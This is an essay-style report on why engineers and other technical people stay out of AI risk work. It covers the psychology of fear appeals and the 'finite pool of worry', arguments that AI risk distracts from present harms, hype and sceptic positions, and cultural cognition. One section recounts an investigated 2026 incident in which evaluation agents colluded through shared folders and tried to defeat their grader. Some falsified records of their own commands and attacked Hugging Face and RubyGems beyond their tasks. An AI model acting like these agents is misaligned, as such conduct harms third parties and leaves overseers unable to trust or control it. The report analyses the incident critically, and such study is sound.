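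Technical skill could make people more or less likely to act on a warning. A software engineer can do things about AI that most people can't, such as building a test or finding a flaw in a safety claim, so her self-efficacy may be higher. But she will also quickly notice when a campaign exaggerates what her work would achieve. A vague promise that "your voice matters" may irritate her even if it satisfies a student in a psychology experiment.

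Technical people may be more receptive to optimism about technology. According to ScheerPost, most respondents in the climate research believed that innovation would be central to solving the problem, and campaigners could use that belief to strengthen demand for action. Engineers who like AI might similarly respond to the idea that making it safe is an interesting technical problem. But their optimism could become false hope if they assume someone else is already solving the problem.

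In the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, fear also worked better for one-time actions than for actions people had to keep repeating. Campaigners could use a warning to get engineers to sign a statement or attend a workshop, but shouldn't expect it to make them change careers. A workshop that teaches engineers how to test a model will at least give them a skill they can use again.

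Neither Field's reading experiment nor the survey at the Harvard event was designed to test the role of efficacy. A better experiment would divide several hundred engineers into four groups. Two groups would read a frightening account of AI risk, and two would read a calm one. In each pair, one group would also get a specific task, with an honest explanation of what it might achieve. All four texts should take the same time to read, so that no group gives up more often merely because its members are more tired.

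A week later, the researchers could ask everyone for an hour of real work, such as checking transcripts in which an AI model may have deceived its user. If Witte is right, the frightened engineers who were given a task should do the most work. The results for the frightened engineers without a task would show whether fear alone still helps a little, as it did in the health experiments, or makes people give up. The researchers should also ask each engineer to estimate the danger before and after the reading. If fear control is at work, some of the frightened engineers without a task should lower their estimates.

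## Do other crises crowd out AI risk?

An engineer who says that war and climate change leave her no room for AI could mean that she is already too worried to take on another danger, or that she thinks her time and money do more good elsewhere. The first is a claim about psychology and the second is about priorities, and either can be true without the other. Someone who worries about both climate change and AI may still have only ten free hours a month, while someone with every weekend free may be too worn out by the news to read another article about catastrophe.

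### Worry and attention

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that as concern about one threat rises, concern about others falls. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding the Disconnect on Global Warming* credits the phrase to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, writing in 1991. Psychologist Elke Weber's *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) applied the idea to climate change, warning that frightening people about global warming might make them care less about other risks.

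Her main evidence came from farmers in Argentina. She and two colleagues had them plan a season's crops twice and rate their worry about politics, the weather, costs and crop prices from 0 to 10. The second time, the farmers also saw a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the weather rose and their worry about politics fell, though nothing political had changed. A finite pool of worry would produce this result, but so would farmers using the scale to rank their worries. A farmer who has just given the weather a 9 may lower politics from 7 to 5 to show that it now comes second, without feeling any calmer about it.

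The COVID-19 pandemic was a much bigger test because it confronted nearly everyone with a new threat at once. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Their answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change had not changed significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. They had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Yet people in the UK seem to have talked about climate change much less. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

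Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the US, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An early version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who grew more worried about the virus tended to grow more worried about the climate too. Weber, a leading proponent of the finite pool of worry, co-wrote the work, which found little evidence for it.

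Some researchers still defend the original idea. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports that when COVID-19 cases rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found a similar pattern after allowing for hurricanes, wildfires and news coverage, although it weakened in 2021 and 2022. But tweets only show what people chose to post. The average climate tweet would become calmer, without anyone worrying less, if frightened people switched to posting about the virus while climate scientists carried on as usual.

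Surveys that follow the same people avoid this problem, but they can miss changes in emotion. Evensen and colleagues asked mainly what people believed, and someone can still believe that climate change is serious while worrying about it less. They recommended that future studies use measures closer to emotion. Sisco and colleagues asked about worry directly, so their result is more important.

If AI risk follows the same pattern, a new war would lead engineers to read and talk about it less without making them think AI is any safer. But their concern may fade more easily than concern about climate change, which Evensen and colleagues suggest had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020, after years of familiarity. Many of the AI researchers who gave a probability of extinction had hardly thought about the subject before, so they had no such settled concern.

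Weber also described single action bias, a different way for one problem to displace another. People who are worried about a risk tend to do one thing about it and then stop, apparently because acting relieves the worry. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often miss the next. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to buy crop insurance, though they may simply have needed less insurance. By analogy, an engineer who signs an open letter about AI may feel that she has dealt with the risk. Weber's examples all concern several actions against the same risk, so they don't show whether donating to a climate charity would also relieve her worry about AI.

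### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the AI risk movement often make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction crowds out concern about harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

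The researchers showed some participants five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw five about present dangers such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a comparison group saw none. Everyone then judged what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment included all three questions.

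The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, which if anything rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. The increase in the third experiment was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

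One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction. The third experiment was larger and found a tiny difference in the other direction. Participants in the second experiment rated one outcome of each kind, while those in the third rated them all, but the simplest explanation is that the second experiment's result was due to chance.

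*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this experiment that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and a person's concern about bias can hold steady while a government moves money from bias research to safety testing. The participants also didn't have to give up anything to read about extinction, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it, and a parliamentary committee that spends its one hearing on rogue AI won't hear from people who lost their benefits to a faulty algorithm. Newspapers and committees have limited attention, and Sisco and colleagues found that a new threat uses up attention. To test the distraction claim properly, researchers would have to track budgets, laws and news coverage. In remarks published by the University of Zurich, Hoes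 said only that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

### Rating a problem and ranking it

People who are polled on how worried they are can call every problem urgent. In the third experiment, participants thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm, but rated the impact of the two about the same. If they meant this literally, they saw a threat to humanity's survival as no worse than bias or misinformation. More likely, they couldn't express the difference on a scale that stops at 10. Either way, such ratings are a poor guide to what people would work on first.

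People asked to rank threats have to choose one over another, and their choice depends on how the question is worded. Evensen and colleagues asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future.

| Bigger threat to the future of | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The UK | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

The same people gave all these answers within the same two weeks. An engineer could likewise rank AI as the top threat to the world and rent as the top threat to her family, and a pollster who asked only one of those questions would miss half of her view. A March 2008 Gallup poll, which the Association for Psychological Science cites, found a similar gap, though respondents weren't ranking threats. Three-quarters of Americans thought global warming had begun or would begin in their lifetime, but only 40% thought it would seriously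 threaten their own way of life.

The UCL survey of AI researchers came closer to a ranking, because each person could name one greatest worry, and about 3% of answers mentioned existential risk. But it covered only worries about AI, so it doesn't show whether a researcher who wrote "misinformation" was more worried about that or about a war in the news. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, a poll showing that AI has climbed people's list of problems may mean that more of them fear for their jobs, and it would tell us little about how many would spend time trying to prevent a catastrophe.

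### The case for working on something else first

In September 2026, days after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk joined calls to slow AI down, the journalist Natasha Lennard responded in The Intercept with *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of the technology. She thought it hardly mattered whether the executives believed their own warnings. The warnings came as opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

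Her argument has force even for someone who trusts the executives completely. People who oppose a data centre know where it will be and who will live near it, and they will know within a year or two whether they have stopped it, whereas an alignment researcher may never find out whether their work mattered. Strong opposition to data centres also may not last, so an organiser who spends this year on superintelligence can't count on having that support later. One can make a similar case for defending democracy. Voters who can't remove their leaders also lose the power to regulate AI, so an engineer who defends fair elections is protecting something that AI safety will need.

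Others have made the distraction argument for years, though they disagree about what the public is being distracted from. The linguist Emily Bender made an early version of the argument with Alex Hanna in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. In May 2026 she pointed to environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). A columnist in The Spectator Australia wanted policymakers to concentrate on civil rights and the use of AI by police. Albergotti (2026) argued in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that the neglected danger was economic and social upheaval. These harms also compete with one another for attention, so anyone who accepts the argument still has to choose among them.

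Perhaps the best reply comes from the philosopher Huw Price. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) starts from the safety engineering rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had spent hours the day before arguing against the launch. NASA's managers told the commission investigating the disaster that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman for the commission put the risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could kill everyone.

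Calling AI risk speculative isn't a reason to set it aside. Critics would need to show that it is extremely unlikely, and Price doubts that many have tried. He sees no need to choose between present and future harms, since regulators have to deal with both and today's decisions may limit what is possible later.

On the same day as Lennard's article, The Nation published a different answer from the left, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) argued that the danger was no longer hypothetical. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one case. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a store of code that programmers across the industry rely on. An engineer who gives priority to existing harms now has to count loss of control among them, at least in this milder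 form. The hacks don't show that extinction is likely, and Lennard could fairly reply that they are a reason to regulate the companies today.

Price's rule shows that some people should be working on AI risk, but not that any particular engineer should, and it applies just as well to nuclear war. Working on climate change first and AI afterwards makes sense only if the work on AI can wait. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could come within a decade, as Evan Hubinger does, can't assume there is time to wait.

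### Ten free hours a month

Solveig, another fictional engineer, writes software for an electricity grid. She has ten free hours a month and wants to know whether to spend them on climate change or AI risk. She compares the two by scale (how much is at stake), tractability (how much of the harm extra work would prevent) and neglect (how few people are already working on it). Multiplying these together gives a rough estimate of what she would achieve:

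lives saved = lives at stake × share saved if the work doubled ÷ people already working × years of work she adds

If she continues for ten years, she will work 1,200 hours, or 0.6 of a 2,000-hour working year. The other inputs below are invented. The figure of 400 million lives for AI is a 5% chance that everyone dies multiplied by 8 billion people. The population figures represent full-time workers over one year.

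| | Climate change | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at stake | 100 million | 400 million |
| Share saved if the work doubled | 5% | 0.1% |
| People already working | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Lives saved by 1,200 hours | 3 | 12 |

AI risk scores four times as high as climate change. Its larger scale raises the score, but its neglect raises it more, because 20,000 people work on AI risk and a million work on climate. Together, scale and neglect outweigh the assumption that climate work is 50 times as tractable. Solveig can now change one input at a time.

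| Change | Climate change | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of AI catastrophe is 1%, not 5% | 3 | 2.4 |
| Doubling AI work saves 0.01%, not 0.1% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 40,000 people work on AI risk, not 20,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Her grid skills make her five times as useful on climate | 15 | 12 |
| She needs 200 hours of study before she can help with AI | 3 | 10 |

The answer reverses if any input is wrong by more than a factor of four in the right direction, so it matters which inputs could be that wrong. Solveig can find out roughly how many people work on each problem, though she will have to decide who counts. She knows her own skills better than anyone, and if they make her five times as useful in climate work, that is reason enough to stay with it. Ten hours a month of her improving wind power forecasts might well be worth more than fifty from an average volunteer.

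The chance of catastrophe is much less certain. Moving from Yann LeCun's estimate to Roman Yampolskiy's would change the result about a hundredfold. Tractability is even less certain. Solveig can estimate how much carbon a better forecast saves, but nobody has measured what share of AI risk would disappear if twice as many people worked on it. It could be 1%, which would raise her total to 120 lives, or zero, or even negative if the extra work mainly helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. Two engineers who agree about the size of the danger can therefore both calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

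The 200 hours of study needed to switch look small over ten years, but they would take all of Solveig's free time for 20 months. If she thinks the outcome will be settled within three years, she has only 360 hours to give, and study would take more than half of them. The advantage of AI work would then fall from four times to less than twice. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have the most urgent reason to switch, but the least time to make switching worthwhile. Solveig could avoid the problem by donating money or doing something that needs no retraining, such as writing to her representatives.

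The formula also assumes that an hour of her time is useful wherever she spends it. A research team may have no work for a volunteer who needs supervision and is available ten hours a month. If so, her true figure for AI research is close to zero, however neglected the field is. Before trusting the table, she should ask a few teams what work they would give her.

The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out other harms people care about, such as the injustice of a biased court system or the loss of a free election. It also ignores everyone who might be born later. Including them would greatly strengthen the case for working on AI risk, since extinction would prevent all of those lives, but many people reject the idea that we owe anything to those who may never exist. Femi, who raises money for malaria nets, might accept every number in the first table and still think he has a stronger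 duty to spend his evening helping a child who is ill today than slightly improving everyone's odds.

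## Why does hype turn technical people away from AI risk?

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall because the field has promised more than it could deliver. One came in the 1970s and another began in the late 1980s. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the winters left AI researchers with a bad reputation for futuristic promises, and that academics responded by caring more about rigorous results than about predictions.

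At a conference in Asilomar in 2017, a woman sat down next to Conitzer and asked him when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. She was serious, and the question startled him. The academics there disliked such speculation, and the history of the idea supported their view. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, but it remained theoretical for over half a century, so a researcher could have ignored it for an entire career without missing anything.

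Engineers too young to remember an AI winter can learn the same caution from bad products. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe one in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from cases doctors already knew about.

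Dorota, the fictional engineer who maintains hospital databases, might have spent months dealing with a tool like that. She would then hear executives' talk of extinction as one more boast about a product, and discount it. Discounting boasts works well for products, because at worst her hospital usually just buys a good one a year late. Ignoring a true warning about extinction could do much more harm.

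It is hard to measure how many people reason like Dorota. In the UCL survey, researchers who didn't call AGI inevitable named hype as a worry more often, but their doubts about AGI may have come before their worry about hype. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a more direct sign in 2025, when interest in their sceptical essay surged after OpenAI's release of GPT-5 disappointed many people. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they found this strange and questioned how good people's evidence had been if one product update could change their view of where AI is heading.

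Hype can't explain everyone's disengagement. Conitzer writes that some AI researchers, when asked, say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". They already accept the largest claim about AI's power, so their disengagement must have another cause.

### What sceptics deny

Someone who calls AI risk hype may doubt that AI is powerful, that it is dangerous, or that the people warning about it mean what they say. Four well-known sceptical positions differ on these points.

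Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a technology's sales pitch but replaces the hope with fear. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching to investors. A campaigner who warns that Meta's advertising controls people's minds is repeating the claim that persuades investors to pay.

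Vinsel's idea casts doubt on the claimed capability and on any danger that depends on it. It applies even to sincere critics, since a frightened critic can repeat a sales pitch without knowing it. Vinsel does not dismiss the harm technology does. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later essay in which he complains that academics condemn such harms in public, then study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

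Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea of criti-hype to warnings of AI doom, and Richard Seymour made a similar argument about company insiders in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). But the idea explains insiders' warnings less well, because an engineer who trains the model has seen what it does, unlike an outside critic who copies a press release.

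Emily Bender and Alex Hanna go further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. The newsletter *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes the book's description of "Doomers" and "Boosters" as two sides of the same coin. According to the book, both believe that AI is inevitable, that it will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well "if we play our cards right". The book calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or nonexistent. So Bender and Hanna deny both the claimed capabilities and the danger of extinction, though they take other harms from AI seriously. They accept that some people in the industry are sincere, since the newsletter describes a subculture there that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god.

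The coin metaphor poorly describes some of the people it is meant to cover. Nate Soares wants humanity to stop building superintelligence, which would be pointless if he thought it inevitable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who are clearly not boosters, announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is milder. In their April 2025 essay they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people had to redesign factories, habits and laws around them. They accept that AI could become very capable, but they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They also argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their view is close to that of Hanneke, the fictional compiler engineer who sees AI as a tool. Narayanan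 and Kapoor dispute how large the danger is, and their argument doesn't depend on whether anyone is lying. They have since changed part of their position, after events I describe below.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball objects mainly to the AI industry setting the terms of the debate. He argues that it has done so by drawing on old tales of intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists then assume that the people who build the technology must know best. Ball rejects the extinction story but does not question the sincerity of those who tell it, since the companies have been so successful that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". His later essay on mathematics shows that he accepts at least some of AI's claimed capability.

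None of these four positions depends on anyone lying. The popular claim that warnings of doom are just advertising is stronger and needs separate evidence.

### What a company's motive can show

The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories about rogue agents attract press coverage and impress potential investors. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), a researcher and artist who writes about AI, noted in mid-November that Anthropic was starting to sell shares that week. Dorota is right to be wary of a company's claims about its own product when it is selling shares.

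Conitzer wonders whether any company would base its marketing on how damaging its product can be. Seymour argues that a company warning of extinction is telling investors that its work is supremely important and deserves enormous sums of money. This is plausible, but a company also has good reasons to play the danger down, because frightened politicians may regulate or ban its product. An engineer who knows only that the company has a financial interest can't tell whether it will exaggerate the danger or understate it.

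OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is hard to explain as advertising, because a company that wanted people to fear its agents would be unlikely to play down an attack by them. Futrelle reports that OpenAI insisted its agents' actions were "benign" after the agents had, according to the researchers who discovered the attack, uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems.

Suppose Dorota thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe, and then hears a warning. How much she should change her mind depends on how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were serious than if it were not. The chances below are invented.

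| Who warns her | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who profits from fear | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| An executive who exaggerates somewhat | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| An engineer who gives up her job to warn people | 3% | 1% | 14% |

The first executive's warning is worthless as evidence, so Dorota's estimate stays at 5%. A motive to exaggerate can make testimony useless without making it evidence that AI is safe, so Dorota would be making a mistake if she grew more relaxed each time an executive said "extinction".

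The third row matters because many people who give warnings don't profit from them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, many sceptics on social media called it a publicity stunt. Futrelle replied that nobody had clearly explained how an ex-employee could be marketing a company by attacking it as he left. Still, most people gain something from giving a warning, which can bring attention, book sales or donations.

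Sincere people can also share a mistake. Ten engineers who read the same essays and eat lunch together are closer to one witness than to ten. If all ten resigned and Dorota treated each as a separate witness, her estimate would rise above 99.9%, which is more than the resignations justify. Ball's complaint about where the insiders' beliefs come from is a strong one here and a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on what anybody in the industry believes.

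### A proof that a computer can check

In August 2026, some people thought Anthropic's AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* correctly explained that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", although AI had made a major advance on a related one. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

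The proof is 17 million lines of code, too long for people to realistically read, but Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted it. Anthropic had a strong motive to exaggerate because it had started selling shares that same week. That was a good reason to check the claim, but the motive no longer mattered once Lean had confirmed that the proof was correct.

This overturns one popular sceptical argument. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, warned that people often mistake more plausible sentences for evidence of thought, and described the technology as "hopelessly stupid". People do make that mistake, but fluent wording can't explain the Riemann proof, because style doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. People can still argue about whether Claude "thinks", but it is much harder to argue that AI companies are only selling an illusion of ability.

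An engineer who distrusts every company can also test some abilities herself. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could. The system built a small, poor model from scratch without further help, then tried improvements when he asked for them. He points out that this doesn't show AI can design a successor better than itself. But the test took only two short requests, and he could check the result without relying on anyone else's claims.

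The proof doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the speed of change. They had warned that tests favour tasks with clear right answers and so exaggerate AI's usefulness elsewhere. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that was very weak evidence of whether it could practise law. Mathematical proofs also have unusually clear right answers. Ball (2026), in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, calls the result a milestone but argues that people still have to interpret what proofs mean. A system that can prove theorems also won't necessarily resist anyone's control, so Dorota could accept everything about the proof and still doubt that AI is dangerous.

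### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Better evidence about behaviour came from the hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a collection of 869 hacking scenarios (Newport, 2026, *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*). An agent proved it had broken into a system by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), by two staff members of METR, an evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

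OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on those began looking for ways to cheat. Some agents noticed traces of others in the store, and on 8 July one began leaving messages there by creating folders. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in.

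The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, looking for ways to replace the software they were supposed to attack, alter records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. One agent directed much of this work, handing out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

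By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries, in which an agent had disguised a command it had run, though always on a small scale.

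Dorota might reasonably ask who paid for this investigation. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential details, and the investigators admit that they chose some of their wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They had only six days on the premises and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they don't cast much doubt on the attack itself.

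Anyone who calls the attack a marketing stunt has to explain why Hugging Face, the victim, reported it first. The company had no reason to invent it. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were behind it.

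The attack also refutes the claim that AI does only what people tell it to do, since nobody told these agents to communicate, deceive the scorer or attack another company. There is now a documented case of AI agents cooperating against their developer's restrictions, although it did not come close to causing extinction. In 2025, *The AI Con* could still call the evidence for its opponents' scenarios nonexistent.

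The incident strengthens some sceptical arguments. Security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, and the record supports them. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, note that an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, weeks before the attack. The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks talk of doomsday distracts from the fact that American regulators no longer function. He may be right about the regulators, but their failure would make a careless company with powerful agents more dangerous.

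Other writers object to the word "rogue". Salvaggio does so in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, and Archer (2026) agrees in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* but maintains that AI still poses risks. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had given them, not pursuing a goal of their own. But the dispute is partly about wording, since alignment researchers' argument about instrumental convergence applies to ordinary goals too, and METR described agents that turned to deception to reach one.

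In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reconsidered their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they had been too confident companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. In 2025 they had argued that controlling AI would require no technical breakthroughs. They now say that known methods would have prevented this attack, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs investment.

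They still think AI is a normal technology. They see the incident as support for their prediction that dangerous behaviour will show up gradually, because the agents attracted worldwide attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Futrelle quotes her as saying that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that future swarms could hide better.

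They agree on most of the facts and disagree about whether the next serious incident will be as easy to see. Investigators could test this by planting evidence of misbehaviour among thousands of agent transcripts and measuring how much of it companies catch as their models improve. Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence in gradual warning is reasonable if the share stays high, but Cotra is probably right if it falls.

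### Why the safety debate needs sceptics

Other writers on the left, where much of the sceptical writing has appeared, have tried to separate the hype from the danger. Futrelle was dismayed that so many progressive critics of AI dismissed the hacks as marketing instead of using them to demand regulation. He pointed out that criminals could direct a similar swarm at a water treatment plant, which should worry even people who find talk of an AI takeover absurd. Jacobin itself published a reply to Seymour's article about two days later. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Leigh Phillips (2026) argued that exaggeration by AI companies doesn't make the danger imaginary.

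Salvaggio's case for including sceptics in the safety debate doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest either. He found the people at conferences on AI risk friendly and well-meaning, with few "cynics and frauds" among them. But as a sceptic, he felt as if he were at a service of somebody else's religion. He says people in policy meetings apologised before raising doubts and insisted that they weren't sceptics. A community in which people apologise for doubting will be slow to find its mistakes, and an engineer who notices the apologies may decide she isn't welcome.

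He worries most that people will trust AI too much. Someone who keeps hearing that superhuman AI is six to ten years away may assume that today's systems are reliable enough to judge benefit claims or run a hospital ward. He also thinks that talk of machines "scheming" makes them sound more capable than they are and draws attention away from the companies that set their goals. His low opinion of AI's abilities now looks wrong, but his warning about trust still holds, because a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still make a dangerous mistake with a patient's records.

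People who doubt big claims could be very useful in AI safety if they also doubted reassuring ones. OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated, but let them share a software store that, as METR understands it, wasn't designed to keep users apart. An engineer who had spent months fixing problems caused by a sepsis tool might have asked for the isolation to be tested.

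## How do moral and political commitments lead people to stay out?

Some engineers would stay out of AI safety even if every company stopped exaggerating, because they think joining would betray something they care about more. A developer who has given her software away for fifteen years may think "AI safety" means a plan to make programmers ask for permission. She can reasonably believe the danger is real and still oppose the plan. But her dislike of the plan might make her doubt the danger, and psychologists have some evidence that people do this.

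### Values and beliefs about danger

Cultural cognition is the theory that people tend to form beliefs about dangers that fit the values of the groups they belong to. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this theory against a simpler explanation, that people worry too little about climate change because they don't understand the science. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 mathematical word problems.

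The researchers measured values on two scales. One ran from support for social ranks to support for equality, and the other from individualism to a belief that society should look after people's needs. People in the more hierarchical and individualist halves of the scales rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and people in the opposite halves rated it at 7.4. The gap was wider among people who knew more science and were better with numbers, whereas it should have been narrower if ignorance caused it. The researchers found the same pattern for nuclear power.

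Kahan and colleagues suggest that people have good personal reasons to share their friends' views on climate change. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but he can lose his friends over it. A refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming may find that his colleagues avoid him, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. People who are good with evidence would then be better at finding reasons to agree with their friends.

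The widening was small, however. Within each group, knowledge and numeracy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in concern, so most of the gap must have existed among people with low scores too. A single survey also can't show that learning science made people's views diverge.

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a later experiment by Kahan, Peters and two others, tested the reasoning directly by asking participants to interpret a table of results that was easy to misread. Suppose 150 of 200 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 45 of 50 who didn't. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, against 90% of the others, but someone who compares only 150 with 45 will think the cream works. Numerate people did better when the table was about a skin treatment. When it was about gun control, their advantage disappeared if the correct answer was unwelcome to their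 political side.

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this result, known as motivated numeracy. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts six failures, three mixed results and one successful replication, in Australia. In emails quoted in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan had objected to one claimed failure because the study differed in its design and range of participants.

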